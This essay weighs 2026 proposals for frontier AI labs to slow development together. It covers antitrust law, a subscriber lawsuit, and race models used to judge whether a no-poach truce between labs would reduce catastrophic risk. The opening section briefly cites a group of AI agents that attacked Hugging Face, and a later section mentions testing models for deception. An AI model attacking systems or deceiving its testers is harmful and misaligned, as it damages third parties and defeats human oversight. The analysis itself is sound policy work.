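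On July 28, employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". By the next day it had more than 1,200 signatures, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Dario Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Shengjia Zhao, whom Meta had hired from OpenAI the year before. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development, but didn't ask any lab to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself. Some wanted more, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and said labs had to coordinate to slow down.

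Amodei went further than the statement on September 12. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that labs must improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a more capable group of agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. An extra year or two of alignment research, he thought, could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

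1. Each lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

All three steps concern how labs build and release models, and none would restrict recruiting.

Amodei acknowledged that some of the second step was "legally challenging". He wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The next day he told CBS that labs should discuss release standards with the government present, according to 龙's *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*.

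Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei on the day the essay appeared. According to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (2026), Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that labs train on, had publicly opposed a slowdown two days earlier.

Altman then said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed a day later that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On September 18, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in California (*Buist v. Anthropic*).

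### What the subscribers have to prove

The plaintiffs allege that the four companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, which would violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act. They want triple damages and an injunction, and they hope to represent everyone in the country who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. Their complaint is about the value of subscriptions, not researchers' pay, so even a complete victory would not settle whether the labs could restrict hiring.

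The plaintiffs' evidence consists of executives' public statements and press reports, whereas the Silicon Valley no-poach cases involved private emails. They call the agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". As Stan explained, the plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew the plan was legally risky, and Altman's decision not to wait for one as a sign of intent.

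This may not be enough, because agreeing with an essay is not the same as promising a competitor to hold back a model, and the request for a waiver could equally show that Anthropic wanted permission before it did anything. Lehane's remark is probably more useful to the plaintiffs, because several weeks of private work could have included such a promise, though the work could also have been limited to safety research. If the judge lets the case proceed, the plaintiffs' lawyers can demand the companies' internal messages to find out whether there was a promise.

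The plaintiffs must also show that they lost something. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that everything was now happening faster, which gives little sign that the labs had slowed down. But if they do, the damages could grow quickly. If 30 million people pay $20 a month and a slowdown makes their subscriptions worth 5% less, they lose $360 million a year, or about $1.1 billion in triple damages.

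The subscribers don't object to the companies asking Congress or a government agency for regulation or an exemption. US antitrust law generally protects joint lobbying, even for rules that would reduce competition, so labs can ask the government to impose a slowdown that could break antitrust law if they arranged it among themselves. The subscribers don't dismiss the danger of AI either. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI could kill everyone if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety.

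No ruling in the case appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

### Whether safety can justify a slowdown

If several steel mills agree to close one day a week, steel becomes scarcer and they can charge more for it. Antitrust lawyers call this an output restriction, and courts normally condemn it under the per se rule. Felstead (2026) pointed out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that an agreement to stop developing and releasing models has the same form. The labs would therefore have to persuade a judge first to apply the rule of reason, and then to accept safety as a justification.

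The main precedent on the second point is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, a 1978 Supreme Court case. The society's code of ethics forbade members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public, since engineers who bid low might cut corners. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act. It reasoned that Congress had already chosen competition, so defendants could argue that a restraint made a market more competitive but not that competition was bad for the public. The Court therefore didn't have to decide whether low-priced engineering was dangerous.

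Amodei's case for a slowdown is close to the argument the Court rejected in 1978, because he thinks commercial competition makes the risks of AI worse. The labs could reply that AI is different in kind, because its risks are catastrophic and most of the people who would suffer never bought anything from a lab. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient for these reasons. But people who drive over a badly built bridge didn't hire the engineer either, so only the scale of the harm is different, and the Court didn't specify how much harm would be enough.

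A better argument might be that some kinds of cooperation help buyers. Customers can't easily tell whether a model is safe. A common test would let them compare models and reward the safer ones, which would plausibly make the market work better. But this argument would justify shared tests and standards, not a limit on how fast each lab may improve its models.

### Which kinds of pause are riskiest

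Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett made the most detailed proposal for a pause. In their scheme, labs test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops working on it, and the other labs are told and pause work on similar models. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. Felstead compared several ways of organising such a pause and considered a law that would require labs to stop.

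| Arrangement | What holds the labs to it | Legal risk under Section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A law requires labs to stop at set thresholds | The law | Very low, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy |
| Each lab decides for itself | Public pressure | Low, since there is no agreement |
| Each lab signs a contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers pauses | Separate contracts | Intermediate |
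| The labs promise one another to pause | A formal agreement | High, since a court might apply the per se rule |

OpenAI's pause in July belongs in the second row. It was legally simple, but a lab that stops alone lets its rivals catch up or pull ahead. Anthropic said in June that it expected to slow down if other labs near the frontier verifiably did the same. A promise on those terms has to specify what triggers the pause, how each lab checks the others and what ends it. Felstead observed that the details needed to make a pause work would also prove an agreement in court.

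The auditor arrangement avoids direct promises between labs, but one lab's failed test still stops another lab's product. If Anthropic's newest model failed a test of whether it helps with biological weapons, Google would have to stop work on a similar, untested model. A judge would probably ask why the auditor couldn't test Google's model first and stop it only if it failed. That version would be easier to defend, but it would give less protection against dangers the test misses, which are one of the main reasons to stop similar models at once.

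### Who wants a waiver

Amodei asked for permission to hold certain conversations, but the companies later seem to have asked for much more. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported in October that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption from antitrust liability for a coordinated slowdown. The administration called this "moat-digging," meaning that established companies were trying to keep competitors out.

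Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, had already said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for an antitrust exemption and new regulations at the same time. He didn't name Anthropic and said this was his personal opinion (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, but the administration was more receptive to Amodei's first step. Amodei noted that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, recommended measures similar to his embedded evaluators.

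Some people who want stricter rules for AI companies also distrust the request. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called it a ruse and proposed a different structure for safety talks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public.

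A slowdown could protect the leader. If a competitor is four months behind and both labs agree to work at half speed, the competitor needs eight months to match the leader's current model, and the leader can sell a better product for twice as long. But Musk endorsed the idea although his company was behind, and Anthropic would give up the chance to extend its lead. The suspicion applies more to a broad exemption than to a narrow one, because a broad exemption could let labs set the pace without anyone checking whether safety required it.

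### Guidance and legislation

Labs may avoid even lawful cooperation if they can't tell what the law allows. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a 2025 paper, describes this fear of antitrust scrutiny and notes that Anthropic had asked regulators which kinds of safety coordination they would permit. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models already released. Felstead suggested in Lawfare that fear of regulators may have been the reason. The reason may also have been ordinary commercial secrecy, which guidance from regulators would not change.

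Miller argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves labs more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. For instance, companies can ask the Justice Department to say in advance whether it would challenge a plan. A federal law on joint research also guarantees that courts will judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to actual losses if the partners notify the government. Joint safety tests could probably qualify, but a promise to limit each lab's own research probably couldn't, because the law mostly excludes such promises.

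In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of contributors whether existing law was adequate or the agencies should give clearer guidance. The agencies were already working on a replacement for their withdrawn guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026) noted that the old guidelines dated from 2000, before algorithmic pricing and AI platforms complicated such collaborations. Several respondents to the agencies' public inquiry asked for protection for joint safety work by AI labs. Felstead wants the new guidelines to explain when a pause would be judged under the rule of reason, though he opposes a general exemption.

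Guidelines would make a federal case against careful labs less likely, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue. The subscribers in *Buist* could have filed the same complaint even if the FTC had approved of everything the labs did.

Congress could give much firmer protection by setting the limits itself, since labs that slowed down because a law required it would need no waiver. In his November essay, Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace the frontier more generally. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI also wants to pace development. In June, Felstead called legislation the cleanest solution but also the least likely in the near term.

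### Whether a waiver would cover hiring

The narrow waiver that Amodei described would not protect a no-poach agreement, because it would cover conversations about safety, not promises to restrict hiring. If Congress exempted "agreements to slow frontier AI development", the labs could argue that a no-poach agreement was one of them, but courts interpret antitrust exemptions narrowly, and a judge would probably want the law to mention hiring. Even if a federal agency granted a waiver, researchers could still sue and California could still apply its own law.

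The labs might do better by arguing that the hiring term was ancillary to a lawful slowdown, just as the Ninth Circuit held that the nurse agencies' non-solicitation term was ancillary. A lab that pauses a training run may worry that its researchers will get bored and leave for a competitor, taking its methods with them. If the lab would refuse to pause without protection against this, the hiring term might be reasonably necessary to the slowdown.

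That argument has a serious weakness. If the slowdown limits what every participating lab can train, a researcher who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic can't push Anthropic past the limit. The researcher could speed up AI development by joining a lab outside the slowdown, but a promise between the participants wouldn't prevent that. A judge might conclude that the term mainly saves the participants money, especially if it covered all their researchers or lasted longer than the slowdown. Emails about the cost of retention packages would make that conclusion almost inevitable.

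The researchers' lawyers could also quote Amodei, who repeated in November that rival labs take more interest in a responsible practice after losing recruits over it. If competition for recruits makes labs safer, it is harder to argue that safety requires reducing that competition.

A much smaller hiring restriction could be easier to defend. Embedded evaluators will learn a lab's secrets, and those who hope for a job there have a reason to be lenient. A contract between the lab and the evaluators' organisation could bar the lab from hiring them for a year after their assignment ends. This would protect the independence of the evaluation, which Amodei's plan relies on to verify any slowdown, and labs could still bid for one another's researchers.

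## Whether an agreement not to poach would make AI development safer

The labs that called for a slowdown in 2026 wanted to limit how fast they develop models. Nobody appears to have proposed an agreement not to poach researchers for the same purpose. *How to pace the US frontier*, published that August by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, comes closest. It lists AI researchers among the things a policy for slowing AI could act on, but doesn't suggest any limit on hiring them.

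Such a truce is therefore hypothetical. Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and Google promise that for two years none of them will hire anyone who does research or engineering on AI models at either of the others, or who did so in the past twelve months. The promise covers safety researchers and people who apply on their own. It doesn't limit chips, hiring from anywhere else, or how fast each lab improves its models. A court would probably strike it down, but its legality is a separate question from whether it would make anyone safer.

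### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. The maximum μ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is small, the teams are so alike that whichever takes the fewest precautions wins. If μ is large, capability decides most races and a team gains little by taking fewer precautions.

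Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by accepting safety below s − Δ, which is also its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, its expected value is s(1 − e). Overtaking therefore doesn't pay as long as

s ≤ Δ/e

The leader takes as many precautions as this allows, so its safety depends only on its lead and the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues' formula for the average risk of disaster gives these results when the enmity, e, is 1.

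| Teams | μ = 1 | μ = 2 | μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 42% | 23% |
| 3 | 75% | 53% | 32% |
| 5 | 83% | 67% | 45% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. The risk falls as capability matters more, because the leading team tends to be further ahead.

### Freezing staff in a close race and a lopsided one

Suppose there are two labs, e is 1, and a group of researchers takes 0.1 units of capability from the lab they leave to the lab that hires them. This changes the gap between the labs by 0.2, and so changes the lead. If the two labs are equally likely to hire the group, the risks are as follows.

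| Leader's lead | Risk with staff frozen | Average risk after the move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 15% |

In a close race, an agreement not to poach keeps the labs close, which is the dangerous situation. With open hiring, either the leader extends its lead or the other lab moves ahead by the same small margin it had trailed by. In a lopsided race, an agreement helps slightly, because the leader can already take nearly full precautions and narrowing its lead would do more harm than widening it would do good.

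The real race in late 2026 looks more like the top row, since OpenAI's best model was one point behind the leader on the Intelligence Index in October. Researchers have also tended to move to Anthropic, which was narrowly ahead for much of the year. In this model, open hiring would be making the race safer by widening Anthropic's lead. That conclusion is fragile because the model doesn't include when capabilities arrive. A leader who pulls ahead might reach dangerous capabilities sooner, with less safety research done.

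An agreement not to poach might help more by reducing enmity (e), which measures how bad a team thinks a rival's success would be. With three teams and μ at 1, halving e lowers the risk from 75% to 53%. Labs that stop poaching from one another might also find it easier to agree on other things. But Anthropic and OpenAI could still worry about each other's success even if they stopped poaching.

New recruits also tell their new lab how far their old one has got. Armstrong and colleagues found that the risk is lowest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. With three teams and both e and μ at 1, the risk is then 67% instead of 75%. By that reasoning, an agreement not to poach would be useful if it kept labs from learning about one another's progress.

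*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) takes a different view of secrecy. In its model, two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance while safety improves at a fixed rate, and both risk a common disaster if the more capable firm gets too far ahead of safety. Whether they race or hold back depends on how serious that risk is, how quickly safety advances and how much the firms earn along the way. Hidden capabilities make holding back harder to sustain, presumably because a firm can't respond to a rival speeding up until it finds out. Labs that are trying to slow down together are closer to this situation than to a single race among strangers, so losing a source of news about rivals would probably be a drawback of a no-poach agreement.

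### Why labs race in Gan's model

An agreement not to poach could also make AI safer by slowing every lab. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) asked how much faster competing labs move than they would under a common rule, and why. His model covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

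In this model, each of three labs devotes a fixed share of its compute to capabilities research, uses 5% for safety and serves customers with the rest. Each lab chooses its research share. Quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of research. The danger of a catastrophe grows as AI systems become more capable and falls as safety knowledge accumulates, so slower development can be safer. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize, and a one-year head start over a rival multiplies a lab's odds of beating that rival by 2.5.

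Labs go too fast in this model for two reasons. They compete for the prize, and each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. A lab will accept another month of delay only if the month reduces the cumulative hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard (the danger added up over the whole period) and e is here the mathematical constant. N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), κ is the effect of a month's head start on the odds (0.075), and π is the prize's share of the industry's value (0.5). The first term is 0.75%, and the second, which comes from the contest, is 7.5%.

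| | Smallest hazard cut worth a month's delay | Compute for capabilities research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the danger it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule for all labs | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

Racing labs get through the period in 18 months, while under a common rule they would take 69 months. Removing the contest first lowers the risk by 63 percentage points, or 91% of the 69-point gap between racing and the common rule. If the labs first take into account all the danger they add, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes only 39% of the original gap. The order matters because the contest and the labs' disregard for some of that danger multiply each other's effects. Averaged over both orders, removing the contest closes 65% of the gap.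 When Gan starts from a 25% probability of catastrophe instead of 75%, the shares fall to 69% if the contest is removed first, 20% if it is removed second, and 44% on average.

These numbers illustrate a mechanism and don't measure real labs. The 75% and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on capabilities research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that share. Impatience and the shared danger can't fully explain such fast racing in the model, so Gan attributes the rest to the contest.

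The model has no variable for researchers, but one can treat an agreement not to poach as a loss of research productivity. A 5% loss at every lab would be slightly more than the earlier estimate for making everyone who changes labs wait a year. With the same compute for research, the labs would finish about two and a half weeks later, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 74%. But each lab would still want the prize just as much, so it would raise the share of its compute used for research from 50% to about 55% and return to its old pace. The model ignores the sales a real lab would lose by taking chips from its customers, so some of the delay might last.

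An agreement not to poach wouldn't reduce the potential reward for winning the race. Karpf noted that Anthropic was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. The agreement might even intensify the race. Gan showed that if every lab published its capabilities findings immediately, the labs would slow to the pace set by the common rule, because none could get ahead. Researchers who change jobs also spread findings, though more slowly and less completely. Preventing those moves lets a lab keep a discovery to itself for longer, which increases the benefit of making it first.

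The truce could have a larger effect by limiting the number of labs at the frontier. In Gan's baseline, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. An agreement that kept a fourth lab from catching up would therefore reduce the risk somewhat. Meta was such a lab in 2025, and it caught up partly by hiring from the leaders. But a truce among three labs already at the frontier doesn't stop a fourth from hiring their staff.

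### Ways round the agreement

Meta would probably benefit most from staying outside the agreement. Of the researchers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 39% went to Anthropic or OpenAI and 21% to Meta. If the agreement had been in force and those 39% had still left, joining the other destinations in the same proportions as everyone else, Meta's share would have risen to about 34%. Some would have stayed at DeepMind, but Meta could also have offered lower pay because its two strongest competitors would not have been bidding.

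Even if Meta also joined, xAI and the Chinese labs would still be outside the agreement. The AI Futures Project put the American lead over China at four to eight months and estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. An agreement not to poach would use up far less of that lead than a halt, because it would slow American labs very little.

The three labs could also recruit from start-ups and from universities, which have already lost more than 80 professors to the large companies. A researcher could leave OpenAI, found a company, and join Google in a reverse acqui-hire after the twelve-month waiting period. The labs could close this loophole by making the waiting period as long as the agreement. But researchers who can't move to another leading lab have more reason to start their own, as the founders of Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking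 Machines Lab did. Most new labs can't afford to reach the frontier, but any that did would add a competitor to the race.

More compute can make up for a modest shortage of researchers. In the earlier model of people and compute, a lab with 10% fewer researchers than it wanted could do the same amount of research with 11% to 13% more compute, whichever of the two elasticities is right. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, it grows by that much in about a month. The lab could pay for some of the chips with what it saved on wages. Compute is a worse substitute for a person with rare judgement, so the agreement would hurt a lab more if it kept the lab from hiring someone like Noam Shazeer.

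Know-how would keep spreading too, though more slowly. A commentary published by LawAI, a legal research institute, called Silicon Valley house parties famous places for it to spread. It also spreads through job interviews. Apple is suing OpenAI, where more than 400 former Apple employees work, alleging that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information from prospective hires, Axios reported. A truce would end job interviews between the three labs, and that might slow leaks more than the hiring ban itself, but their staff would still go to the same parties and read the same papers.

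An agreement not to poach also wouldn't limit research done by AI systems. Axios reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code by June 2026. According to the extrapolation quoted earlier, Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027. At that point, an agreement signed in December 2026 would have about a year and a half left, and each lab could add research capacity by running more copies of its own model.

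### What it would cost

Researchers would lose pay and opportunities. The Silicon Valley agreements cut salaries by an estimated 5.6%, and a truce between frontier labs could easily cut them further, because star researchers' pay depends so much on outside offers. *Employment Negotiations*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, points out that such agreements can also stunt careers. A researcher whose speciality has fallen out of favour at one lab might have nowhere else to practise it with comparable chips. The lost pay would go to the researchers' employers and not to safety.

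The more serious problem would be that researchers couldn't leave for a rival lab. In September 2026, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Under a no-poaching agreement, someone in his position could still resign and criticise the company. But fewer people would do so if they couldn't work at OpenAI or Google afterwards, and managers who knew this would have less reason to act on their concerns.

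Safety researchers would also lose the freedom to move between labs. Under the agreement, Jan Leike could not have taken his work from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024, when his team was short of compute. He could have gone to a university, where he wouldn't have had a frontier model to study, or stayed at OpenAI and kept asking for compute. A lab that neglects its safety team normally risks losing it to a competitor that will treat it better, and the truce would remove that risk for two years.

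An agreement not to poach would also weaken the pressure from recruits that, according to Amodei, makes rival labs more interested in responsible practices. Graduates and professors could still tell a lab why they had turned it down, but a researcher with inside knowledge of OpenAI or Google couldn't make the same point by moving to Anthropic.

### When a truce might be worth it

An agreement not to poach makes most sense when one lab is well ahead and wants to use part of its lead for safety work. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and plans three months of testing. If a rival hires the people who ran the leader's last training run and cuts the gap to two months, the leader can't finish the tests without falling behind. The agreement would let it finish. This is the lopsided case in the race model, and it assumes the leader would use the time for testing.

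A promise not to poach is also easy to check. People list their employers online, and the departure of anyone important becomes news within days, whereas checking how a lab uses its chips requires inspectors with access to its systems. In simulation games run by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, agreements to slow down were hard to trust and deception was common. Labs that had kept a simple promise for a few months might be more willing to make a bigger one.

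But labs that trust one another enough to stop hiring each other's researchers could agree on something more useful. Katja Grace asked on the AI Impacts blog why Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who all say AI could be disastrous, couldn't simply agree to pause. Competition law and distrust are part of the reason, and both are also obstacles to an agreement not to poach. Such an agreement would use up goodwill and legal effort but barely change the speed of development.

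An agreement not to poach would also do the most harm to the people best placed to object from inside the labs. Because the leading labs are so close together in the race and Meta would be free to hire from all of them, the agreement would probably make AI development slightly less safe. That would change if one careful lab had a long lead and every serious competitor had signed.

### More direct remedies

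Gan's baseline allows a rough comparison with measures that act on speed or safety directly.

| Change | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Safety research becomes 25% more productive | 66% |
| One lab almost stops capabilities research on its own | 57% |
| Every lab spends 25% of its compute on safety | 54% |
| A common rule delays all labs by up to a year | 47% |

Even the least effective of these has a much larger effect than the one-percentage-point improvement from the truce before the labs responded. But labs respond to safer conditions too. When safety research becomes more productive, they raise their research share from 50% to 61%, which offsets part of the benefit.

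A law could impose the common rule. The AI Futures Project suggested that the government require labs to spend perhaps 70% of their compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research, which would leave 5% for capabilities. Because regulators can't easily tell safety research from capabilities research, labs would have to publish the results and most of the code from their safety research. A lab that disguised capabilities work as safety work would then have to share its discoveries with its rivals.

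The group also proposed letting labs use only models at least nine months old for AI research, which would restrict automated researchers as a hiring truce can't. It would prefer to limit each company's estimated risk, perhaps to 1% a month. That would allow fast progress when it was safe, but it depends on assessors whom companies will lobby and governments might misuse.

Some other proposals focus on releases. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, Amodei has suggested an agency like the US aviation regulator, with the power to halt a dangerous release, and Hassabis wants a body that reviews models before launch. Blocking a release protects the public from that model, but a lab could still use it internally to build the next one.

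Limits on compute are easier to check than limits on research, because large training runs need many chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China cap the number of operations in a training run and track AI chips to enforce the cap. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, then after a year a developer could do within the cap what used to take six times as much compute. The cap therefore needs to be combined with the paper's other proposal, a legal ban on research that advances towards superintelligence. Such a ban would restrict what researchers work on but leave them free to choose an employer.

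Labs could also share safety staff. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several ways for labs to cooperate, including testing one another's models, reporting incidents and pooling compute for safety work. Lending staff would fit well with these. For example, OpenAI could lend Google five researchers who test models for deception. Google would learn their methods, and the researchers would return to OpenAI after six months. Amodei's embedded evaluators do a similar job but come from outside the industry. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and Anthropic has begun working with some of these evaluators.

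Seconded researchers would see the host lab's secrets, so each lab would want to limit what they could share with their own labs. An article in Lawfare warned that collaboration requiring access to unreleased models may also face more legal uncertainty. Still, secondments would spread safety methods without permanently taking safety researchers away from any lab.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a different bargain, in which a laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being first are high, this works only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. A leading AI lab might share safety methods and less dangerous technical advances with a competitor that agrees to hold back. An agreement not to poach gives the laggard no such discoveries and takes away one of its best ways to catch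 up.

If labs insisted on an agreement not to poach anyway, they could at least exempt safety researchers. That would have let Leike move, and it would keep some pressure on labs to treat their safety teams well. But it would be hard to decide who qualifies. John Schulman worked on both safety and capabilities, and a lab could hire a reinforcement learning specialist for its alignment team and reassign them to capabilities work a month later.

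A version of the AI Futures Project's publication rule could help police the exemption for safety researchers. A lab could hire a safety researcher from another signatory only if it published that person's work until the truce ended, except for details that would help someone misuse a model. The lab would then have little reason to use the exemption to hire capabilities researchers, because its competitors would get their discoveries too.
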